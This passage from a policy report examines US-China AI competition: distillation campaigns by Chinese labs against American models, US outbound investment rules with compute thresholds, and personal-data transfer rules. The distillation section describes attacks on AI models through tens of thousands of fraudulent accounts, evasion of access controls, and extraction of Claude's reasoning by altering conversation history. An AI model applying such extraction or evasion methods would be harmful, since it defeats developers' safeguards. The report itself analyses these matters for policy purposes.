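The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each. DeepSeek, the most famous of them, made about 1 per cent of the exchanges. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched technical data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

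Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and said that such attacks did not come only from China.

In June 2026, Anthropic told members of Congress that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to a news report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that seven Chinese laboratories, including that of the phone maker Xiaomi, had attacked its models since the February disclosure.

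Outsiders cannot check these figures, because only Anthropic holds the logs. In September, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and say the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. They also accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on a large amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5.

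Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, but V3 and R1 were already public by the end of January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download under a licence that permits almost any use. These errors do not clear either company, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of everything in it.

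### How much distillation explains

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the named companies' development. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the primary factor.

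DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million, or about 0.002 per cent of V3's training data. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would produce about 300 billion tokens, equal to about 2 per cent of V3's training data.

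This text is more valuable than its volume suggests, however. DeepSeek used most of the 14.8 trillion tokens to train V3 in general knowledge and language. It then used about 1.5 million carefully chosen examples to train the model to follow instructions, and 150,000 good answers from Claude would be a tenth of that collection. Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's campaign took place, so V3 may not have been trained on any of these exchanges. The comparison shows only that a small number of answers could matter at this later stage.

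Distillation saves a developer money mainly on research, because the developer benefits from experiments that an American company has already paid for. The September advisory calls DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data gained through distillation. But buying the answers would have added little to that figure. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for output from a mid-range Claude model, 300 million tokens cost $4,500. DeepSeek also said from the start that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research.

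A better test of whether distillation is central to Chinese AI development began in October 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers could collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), one of the new measures stops users from altering a conversation's history, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. If distillation is central, a cut of that size should set Chinese developers back badly.

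In the one case of harm reported so far, Z.AI missed its plan to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas data centres threatened to delay it until 2027. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

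A delay of a few weeks fits Toner's view better than the government's. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources at one company, which could also draw on answers it had collected before October. The models that Chinese developers release in 2027 will provide more evidence of how much those developers depended on American models.

Anthropic has a particular stake in the answer because it has long supported chip controls, and critics say the success of Chinese models proves that those controls do not work. Anthropic replies that this success depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. The second point is partly true, since training any large model on another model's outputs takes a lot of computing power. The first point is a good defence of the controls only if distillation explains much of the Chinese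 models' progress.

### Washington's response in 2026

The White House first responded on 23 April. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, PBS (2026) reported. He named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). He promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren objected that the government had committed to exploring measures but had not taken any.

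Congress has considered going further with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which was introduced in the House on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require official assessments of attacks on American models, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. It still needs to pass the full House and the Senate.

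The House Select Committee wants to treat distillation without permission as industrial espionage. In April it recommended that the State Department refer suitable cases for prosecution under economic espionage and computer fraud laws. It also wants Congress to define "adversarial distillation" as a controlled transfer of technology. Its proposed definition would cover distillation that involves getting around access controls, using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid using a model's answers to build a competitor.

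The last of these criteria would give private companies unusual power. Each developer writes its own terms of service, so it could widen or narrow the scope of a federal control by changing them. For example, a developer that dropped its ban on training competitors would narrow the control without changing the national security risk. The other two criteria concern deception and unauthorised access, which a court could assess without relying on a company's commercial preferences.

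The committee also asked that BIS consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the government had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but had held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. According to Zhou, as of mid-October the government had not listed any company over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice.

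Adding a company to the Entity List might do little to stop distillation. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, but according to the September advisory, the company had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. The list restricts exports, and an answer from an API is probably not an export under current law. A listing could still hurt a company by cutting it off from American chips or frightening its foreign customers. Anthropic has suggested penalties that exploit Alibaba's ties to the United States, noting that the company does business there, its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and it answers to American investors and regulators.

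At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese officials that collecting American models' answers could sometimes amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the joint advisory in September. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they do not tell companies to distil American models.

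The advisory leaves most of the work to developers. It recommends that they look for suspicious patterns of use, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. Altering answers risks harming ordinary customers, because a company that makes thousands of similar requests may be checking invoices rather than distilling the model. A customer whose account is wrongly blocked can complain, but one who is quietly given worse answers may never find out.

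### Common practice, contracts and competition

The Chinese officials in Chengdu were right that distillation is standard practice. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often use commercial models' answers in their research. American developers accept this. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission.

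That definition fits the accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure, but some cases are less clear. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. A published paper is hardly covert, but the work may well have broken OpenAI's terms because Alibaba competes with OpenAI. The false identities are stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the training method.

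Whether the government should get involved depends partly on what law the distillers have broken. Toner describes the breach of a developer's terms as a contractual violation, which would normally be a matter for the two parties. She adds that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. An American developer would have trouble enforcing a judgment in Hangzhou, however, so a contract offers little protection against a company there.

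Supporters of government action also emphasise the fraud. Anthropic says the services supplying Chinese laboratories use stolen credit cards and credentials belonging to real companies. Using stolen cards and credentials is a crime regardless of what is done with the model's answers. The fraud is a good reason to prosecute the people who run these services, but it does not show that training on a model's answers should itself be illegal.

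Critics also suspect that American companies are using national security to protect their business. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the accusations as the basis for a new round of technology controls, which they attribute to American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Many of those models are free to download and compete with products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Critics accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, Fortune (2026) noted that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims.

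The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't refute the security argument. Anthropic says that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, so anyone can use them for cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Anthropic also loses paying customers through its ownership rule, which suggests that sales are not its only motive. But a Chinese laboratory that built an equally capable model without American help could also leave out the safeguards. Blocking distillation therefore reduces the risk only to the extent that it prevents or delays such models.

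Toner worries that a narrow focus on distillation would distract from worse losses, such as the theft of a model's weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Better defences against distillation would not have prevented any of these thefts. Toner therefore favours measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies watch for misuse of their models.

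## Limits on American investment in Chinese AI

Chinese developers get American know-how through distillation and theft, but also from investors, who share it voluntarily along with their money. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program (OISP) has banned Americans from investing in some Chinese AI developers and required them to report investments in others. In October 2026, the Treasury proposed banning nearly all of the AI investments that Americans now only have to report.

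### What an investor brings besides money

Chinese AI developers can raise capital from large technology companies, domestic funds, local governments and the Hong Kong stock exchange. The case for restricting American investment therefore rests largely on the "intangible benefits" that come with the money, such as contacts and credibility.

A partner at the California fund who joins the Hangzhou company's board may be able to tell it which Silicon Valley engineers are ready to change jobs, how other start-ups price their APIs and which large customers want a new supplier. The fund's name may also persuade a Singaporean or Saudi investor to join the next round. None of this requires an export licence unless the advice includes controlled technology. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense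 of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can".

The programme's design partly follows this reasoning. It covers shares, joint ventures, and loans that come with a board seat or a share of the profits. It leaves out ordinary loans, where the lender seldom advises the borrower on whom to hire.

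Lawyers often call the programme "reverse CFIUS", after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies. The nickname is a little misleading because CFIUS reviews individual deals, while the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that the outbound programme involves no case-by-case review. Investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, must be reported or is unrestricted, and the Treasury may penalise them later if they get it wrong.

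### How the current rule works

The current rule, Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (U.S. Treasury, 2024), applies to US persons, meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. A French investor who closes a deal while visiting San Francisco is therefore covered.

An American company must also report notifiable deals by the foreign businesses it controls and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent them from making deals that would be illegal for an American. A company controls a business if it holds more than half the votes in the business or on its board, or runs it as a general partner or a fund's investment adviser. In a chain of subsidiaries, the Treasury attributes each subsidiary's holdings to its parent in full. If an American firm owns 60 per cent of a Singapore company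 that owns 60 per cent of a Shanghai fund, the American firm controls the fund, although multiplying the stakes would give it only 36 per cent.

The rule also applies personally to Americans who work for foreign investors. An American director of a Singaporean fund, for example, may not direct a deal that the rule bars Americans from making. The director can comply by staying out of the decision, the documents and the negotiations.

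The target of the investment must be a "covered foreign person", which usually means a Chinese person or company that engages in one of the listed activities in AI, chips or quantum technology. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It also counts if the Chinese government, Chinese companies or Chinese citizens own at least half of it, not counting citizens who are also American citizens or permanent residents. For example, a Cayman Islands company is Chinese under the rule if two founders in Hangzhou own 55 per cent of it.

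A second test covers companies that do not develop AI themselves but depend on a company that does. A company meets this test if it has a stake or board seat in a covered business, or contractual control over one, and either gets more than half its revenue or net income from such businesses or spends more than half its capital or operating budget through them. Without this test, an investor could buy into a holding company that owned a Chinese developer and argue that the holding company developed nothing itself.

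Covered transactions include buying shares or debt that can convert into shares, converting that debt, and making loans with rights typical of shareholders. Setting up a new business in China can count, and so can a joint venture with a Chinese partner anywhere in the world. An American who invests in a foreign fund is covered if they know the fund will probably invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology, and the fund then makes an investment that the rule would restrict for an American.

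### Exceptions and what an investor must know

The most important exception covers securities publicly traded on any exchange in any country. Americans may also buy mutual funds and index funds registered with the US securities regulator. A limited partner, who supplies money to a private fund without managing it, is exempt for commitments of up to $2 million. A limited partner who commits more is exempt if the fund agrees by contract not to use that partner's money for restricted deals.

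An investor loses these exceptions by acquiring rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. Those protections include the right to block the sale of the whole company and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, but not a seat on the board. This condition fits the worry about intangible benefits, since it separates passive shareholders from those who help run the business.

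Other exceptions cover employees' share options, investments under binding commitments made before 2 January 2025, and purchases of a company's entire Chinese-owned stake, provided the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. The Treasury can also exempt a deal it finds to be in the national interest.

An investor breaks the rule only if it knew, or had reason to know, the relevant facts at the time, the same standard as in the export regulations. The Treasury considers whether the investor made "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", which includes questioning the company, seeking contractual assurances and checking public and commercial databases. It would be a warning sign if the Hangzhou company's founders refused to say how much computing power they used to train their model. If an investor learns after the deal that the rule covered it, the investor must notify the Treasury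 within 30 days, even if the deal was banned.

Investors must report notifiable deals no later than 30 days after completion, so the Treasury often learns of an investment after the company has received the money. The report includes the commercial reason for the deal, the stake and any board seats, and the known uses of the company's products. The maximum civil penalty for a violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell its stake if the deal was banned.

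### The tests for AI

The rule's definition of an AI system is much like the broad statutory definition described earlier, but it also covers any product that uses such a system. Most AI products would meet this definition, so the consequences depend on the system's intended use and how many computational operations were used to train it.

| What the Chinese company develops | Consequence for the American investor |
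|---|---|
| AI designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10^24 operations, using primarily biological sequence data | Ban |
| AI designed for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use that does not meet the stricter test in the first row | Notice |
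| AI that the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notice |
| Any other AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notice |

The two military and surveillance tests differ in a few words. For example, a company might build a camera system that can follow individuals through a crowd, and sell it only to shopping centres to count visitors. The design might suit mass surveillance, but if the company doesn't intend that use, an investor may only have to give notice. If the company plans to sell the system to the police for mass surveillance, the investment is illegal. An investor can inspect a product's design fairly easily, but the founders' intentions are harder to establish and can change after the deal.

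A deal that would otherwise require only notice becomes illegal if the company is on the Entity List or one of several other government lists. The company must still do something the rule covers, so an Entity List company that made only office furniture would be outside the rule.

Under the rule, a company counts as the developer of an AI system only if it designs or substantively modifies the underlying model, so using a third-party model in a product is not enough by itself. Fine-tuning a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use generally doesn't count either, unless the model is used for one of several sensitive purposes, such as surveillance or controlling robots.

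### A venture fund at three levels of computing power

Suppose the California fund is only now buying its 10 percent stake in the Hangzhou company, for $20 million. The company makes a general chatbot, doesn't intend it for any of the listed uses, and isn't on any government list, so how the rules treat the purchase depends only on the computing power used to train the chatbot.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, times the number of tokens in the training data. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. If the company trained a small model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

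6 × 2 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 operations

This is below 10^23, so the fund may buy the shares without telling anyone.

DeepSeek's V3 can stand for the middle level. It uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The fund may invest in the developer of such a model but must notify the Treasury within 30 days. This estimate is well below the earlier ceiling of 2 × 10^25 for V3, because that ceiling is based on every chip running at full speed throughout.

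A larger model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens crosses the upper threshold:

6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

The fund may not invest at all, and a violation could cost it up to $40 million, twice the price of its stake.

The middle case shows a weakness in the thresholds. V3 was among the strongest models in the world when it came out, just before the rule took effect, yet investing in the developer of a similar model would have required only a report. Like the threshold for rented computing power, these thresholds also loosen over time, and the Treasury committed to reassessing them periodically.

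### What the COINS Act changed

The COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the programme "express statutory authorization", according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). A future president wanting to abandon the programme would now need Congress to repeal the law.

The act also made Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia countries of concern alongside China. It extended the programme beyond its three original sectors to cover supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. It lets the Treasury Secretary add other technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments.

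The act replaces the test for covered companies based on revenue and spending with one based on direct or indirect ownership of 50 per cent, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). For investors trying to identify these companies, the change could matter more than the new countries, because they can usually check ownership more easily than the accounts of a private company's subsidiaries. Skadden, however, doubts that it will have much practical effect.

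Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* lists several provisions meant to help investors comply. The Treasury must set up a process for giving investors nonbinding answers about whether it would prohibit a deal. It must also publish a database of covered companies, but this will be incomplete, so investors cannot assume that a deal is allowed because the company isn't listed.

These changes do not apply until the Treasury issues new regulations. Congress gave it 450 days, which puts the deadline at 13 March 2027.

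### The proposal of 22 October 2026

The Treasury's draft regulations, published on 22 October 2026, go considerably further than the act required. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that they would ban investment in a covered company that develops any "SI system", the administration's new name for an AI system. They would also remove the compute thresholds and the separate treatment of military, surveillance and commercial uses.

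According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single measure to identify the advanced models. The proposed definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. American venture funds could not invest in a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, even if it had trained only a small model.

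The proposal would also ban an otherwise notifiable deal if the target or an affiliate is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of what it considers Chinese military companies, or on a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. The 1260H provision would matter for activities that stay notifiable, such as making older types of chips or the connections between processors in a supercomputer. It would make little difference to AI developers, since the general ban would already cover them.

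The proposed rule would add biotechnology to the sectors in which investment is banned. The list includes brain-computer interfaces, gene sequencing technology and biological systems used to produce drugs or biofuels, mostly without technical limits. Rhodium had expected the Treasury to begin by asking for notice of investments, to learn where the risks lay. Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) reports that the Treasury's reasons include the spread of biological weapons and the security of American supply chains.

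Wiseman and Tang report that the new rule would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and continue to exempt stock purchases. The current rule has no minimum for a direct stake in a private company.

The table shows variations on the Hangzhou example. The fund pays $20 million in every row except the last, and the developer is not on any government list unless the row mentions one.

| Developer or deal | Rule now in force | October proposal |
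|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained with 4.8 × 10^22 operations | No duty | Ban |
| Robot-control model of the same size | Notice | Ban |
| Chatbot trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Notice | Ban |
| The same chatbot, from a developer on the Entity List | Ban | Ban |
| Chatbot trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations | Ban | Ban |
| $40,000 stake in the developer of the 3.3 × 10^24 chatbot | Notice | No duty |

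The proposal would affect small developers most. A fund is already barred from investing in a frontier laboratory in China, but it needs little paperwork to back a dozen young companies there with modest models.

Comments on the draft close on 7 December 2026, and the Treasury may still change it. Wiley confirms that the existing rule applies in the meantime and that the new one would not be retroactive. The California fund could therefore keep a stake it had bought lawfully, but buying more shares in the company's next funding round would be a new transaction, which the final rule might forbid.

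### Notices and the first penalty

The Treasury Department received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. They came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and covered both chips and AI.

It is hard to tell whether this number is high or low. Few notices could mean that the rule deterred investors, that Americans had already left the market, or that investors ignored the rule. The Treasury has not published the value of the reported deals or estimated how many investors gave up a deal because of the rule. It says it has been watching for investments that may have been illegal or unreported.

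The Treasury issued its first penalty under the Outbound Investment Security Program in July 2026, fining the American company Amidi $200,000, and announced it on 7 October. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai developer of AI for robots, in April 2025. Amidi, which also owns the start-up investor Plug and Play, did not report the deal. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (方, 2026), the Treasury found the deal through routine monitoring and did not explain how it calculated the fine.

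The investment was legal, but Amidi paid a penalty of more than twice its value for failing to file a form, which gives small investors a good reason to take reporting seriously. The rule applied even though the buyer and the target were both Chinese and only the buyer's parent was American. The same purchase would exceed the $50,000 minimum in the October proposal, and a ban on investing in developers of any SI system would forbid it.

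### Why American venture investment fell

American investors once played a large part in Chinese AI. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 401 deals with American participation between 2015 and 2021, or 17 per cent of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, 37 per cent of the money such companies raised. The $40.2 billion includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so the American contribution was smaller.

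American venture investment in China then fell by about 70 per cent, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. These figures cover all industries, and the drop came before Biden signed the outbound investment order in August 2023.

Other factors also discouraged American investment in Chinese start-ups. Beijing halted the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020 and then put pressure on large internet companies, including the ride-hailing firm Didi, which left the New York Stock Exchange in 2022. Venture funds make most of their money when a start-up lists its shares or a larger company buys it, so these events made Chinese start-ups much less attractive. Lockdowns during the pandemic weakened China's economy, and rising American interest rates reduced venture investment everywhere.

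The prospect of US controls probably helped discourage American investment in Chinese AI before any rule existed. Members of Congress had been proposing outbound controls since 2021, and fund managers would have taken that into account because venture funds typically hold investments for years. In June 2023 Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, announced that it would separate from its Chinese business. In July the House Select Committee began questioning other American venture firms about their Chinese investments.

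The rule therefore cannot have caused most of the decline, but it could still be keeping American funds from returning. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave investors a new reason to consider Chinese AI, just as the rule put the largest developers off limits. No published estimate separates this effect from the others.

### Benchmark and Manus

Within months, an American investment in the start-up behind Manus tested the rule. Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis with little supervision, attracted worldwide attention in March 2025. The start-up had Chinese founders. In April the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a funding round that reportedly raised $75 million for it, and Semafor reported in May that the Treasury had asked Benchmark about the investment.

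Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rule did not apply, mainly because Manus built its product on other companies' models. The rule's text gives some support to that view. An agent that runs on a model is an AI system, but its maker counts as a developer only if it designs or substantively modifies that model. A company that only sent requests to Anthropic's Claude would be outside the rule.

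However, one of Manus's founders had said that Manus also used fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Fine-tuning a model for a commercial product might count as substantive modification, and many of the Qwen models then available had been trained with more than 10^23 operations. On that reading, Benchmark should at least have filed a notice. The rule does not specify whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count the operations someone else used to train it, so neither reading is clearly wrong.

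A second difficulty was determining whether Manus was a Chinese company. Its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, and Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Under the current rule, a company with such addresses still counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens own at least half of it. If outside investors had reduced the founders' stake below half, the Treasury would have had to show that management still directed the company from China. Rhodium Group says that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move.

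The Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, and the Chinese authorities then examined the sale under their own rules. Meta said no Chinese ownership would remain, which is roughly what the US rule's exception for buying out Chinese owners requires.

The October proposal would settle most of these points against an investor in Benchmark's position. The definition of an SI system covers agent software, so it would matter much less who trained the model. A company's principal place of business would include the place where it carries out its main activities, even if its formal headquarters were elsewhere. A company would also be covered if a Chinese citizen could direct its management, by contract or otherwise. The current rule applies that test only to control by the Chinese government.

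These changes would make it harder for a company to escape the rule by changing its address, but they could also cover a company that really has left China. American funds could not invest in a start-up with American customers, engineers in Singapore and one controlling founder who still holds a Chinese passport, even if it did no business in China.

### Breadth and the loss of information

Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the proposal would change. Wiley describes its changes to the covered technologies and countries as "modest", while Rhodium calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has often preferred to make deals with Beijing. Rhodium's description fits AI better, because the ban would treat developers of homework software the same as developers of targeting software.

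The Treasury can answer that narrower tests have not worked well. The compute thresholds would have allowed an investment in a model like V3, and the tests of intended use depend on what founders tell their investors. A flat ban is also easier to follow, because a fund would no longer have to estimate a start-up's training compute, which the start-up may not have recorded or may not want to reveal.

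Convenience for investors does not justify every ban, however, and the Treasury had other options. It could have lowered the upper threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, which would have barred investment in the developer of a model like V3 but not in small developers. It could also have kept the notices for small developers, which describe each Chinese company's products, owners and known customers. A ban would stop most of those notices, and the government would know less about young companies that may become important later.

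A ban on funding any AI developer fits the goal of keeping a general American lead better than it fits the narrower purposes Congress stated in the COINS Act.

### Money China can find elsewhere

Critics also doubt that banning American investment achieves much, because China has so much capital of its own. DeepSeek grew with funding from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns it. Manus had Chinese backers before Benchmark invested. If the California fund withdraws its $20 million, another investor can probably replace it within weeks.

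Supporters reply that a Chinese investor who replaces an American one may bring money but not contacts in California. That is plausible for a young company that wants to sell abroad, as Manus did. It is less convincing for a developer like DeepSeek, which hired most of its researchers in China and built strong models without a foreign investor's advice. Chinese venture funds also have two decades of experience, and several gained theirs as partners of American firms. Nobody has measured how much the intangible benefits of American investment are worth, although the main argument for the programme depends on them.

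Chinese companies can also get money and advice from investors in other countries. Rhodium reports that the Treasury worries about European drug companies keeping access to Chinese biotechnology that their American competitors would lose. The same could happen in AI if a fund in London or Abu Dhabi replaced one in California. The current rule lets the Treasury exempt deals involving countries that address similar risks themselves, and Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching controls. Until they do, American investors will lose returns and influence because of the ban, while Chinese companies will lose only the benefits that investors elsewhere can't provide.

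The programme may still be worth having despite its modest effect. It costs the government little to run, and it stops American pension funds and universities from financing a Chinese weapons developer through a private fund. But the more easily Chinese companies can replace American capital, the weaker the case for extending the ban to thousands of harmless companies.

### Listed shares

The exception for publicly traded securities leaves the largest gap. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu is on the Entity List, so an American fund that bought a private stake in it would break the rule. The same fund may buy any number of Zhipu's shares on the exchange, as long as it gets no special rights. It may also buy shares in Alibaba in New York. The October proposal would keep this exception.

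The exception for listed shares is reasonable because an investor usually buys them from another shareholder, so the company receives nothing directly, and a holder of a few thousand shares doesn't introduce the company to engineers. A ban would also be very hard to enforce, because millions of Americans own Chinese shares through index funds and pensions. The government can use a separate sanctions list to forbid Americans from trading the shares of particular Chinese companies.

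American purchases of listed shares still help the companies. Strong demand pushes up the share price, so a company can raise more money by issuing new shares, and its stock options become more attractive to engineers. Early investors can also sell at a profit and put the proceeds into younger start-ups. These benefits are financial, so the exception is consistent with a programme aimed at advice and contacts. If the Treasury wants to limit the money itself, the exception still allows the larger share of it.

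## Data, research cooperation and Chinese models in the United States

Besides money and chips, American partners can give Chinese developers data and research, such as a hospital's patient records that would help train a model or a university's unpublished methods. Export and investment rules only partly cover such exchanges. A Justice Department rule now limits transfers of personal data, and conditions on federal grants limit some joint research. There is a separate dispute over Chinese models, which many American companies use.

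### Which personal data the Justice Department protects

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect on 8 April 2025 as Part 202 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It restricts deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to "bulk" sensitive data about Americans. The threshold for "bulk" depends on the type of data.

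| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as data on a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

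The thresholds apply to the total data an American party gives the same foreign party over 12 months. If a hospital sold the Hangzhou company scans of 4,000 patients in January, another 4,000 in May and another 4,000 in September, it would have supplied data on 12,000 people, which is over the limit for health data. If a data set mixes several types, the lowest threshold applies. Records of 2,000 patients would normally be well below the limit, but adding the voice prints those patients use to log in would lower the limit to 1,000.

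The rule covers data even when it is anonymised or encrypted. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) explains why anonymisation, which privacy law usually accepts as protection, is not enough here. In 2019 the New York Times analysed 50 billion supposedly anonymous location records from 12 million Americans and used them to track a senior defence official from the Pentagon to his home.

The restrictions cover any amount, however small, of two kinds of data: precise locations at listed government sites, and personal data that a seller markets as being about federal employees or soldiers.

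### Which deals are banned

The rule bans data brokerage, which includes selling data, licensing access to it and similar commercial deals. Deals with a Chinese supplier, employee or active investor remain legal if the American party follows security requirements set by the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. An American clinic could pay the Hangzhou company to maintain its computers if the clinic took the required steps to protect its patients' records. Even with these protections, the rule bans such deals when they involve bulk genomic and other molecular data, or blood and tissue samples that could yield such data.

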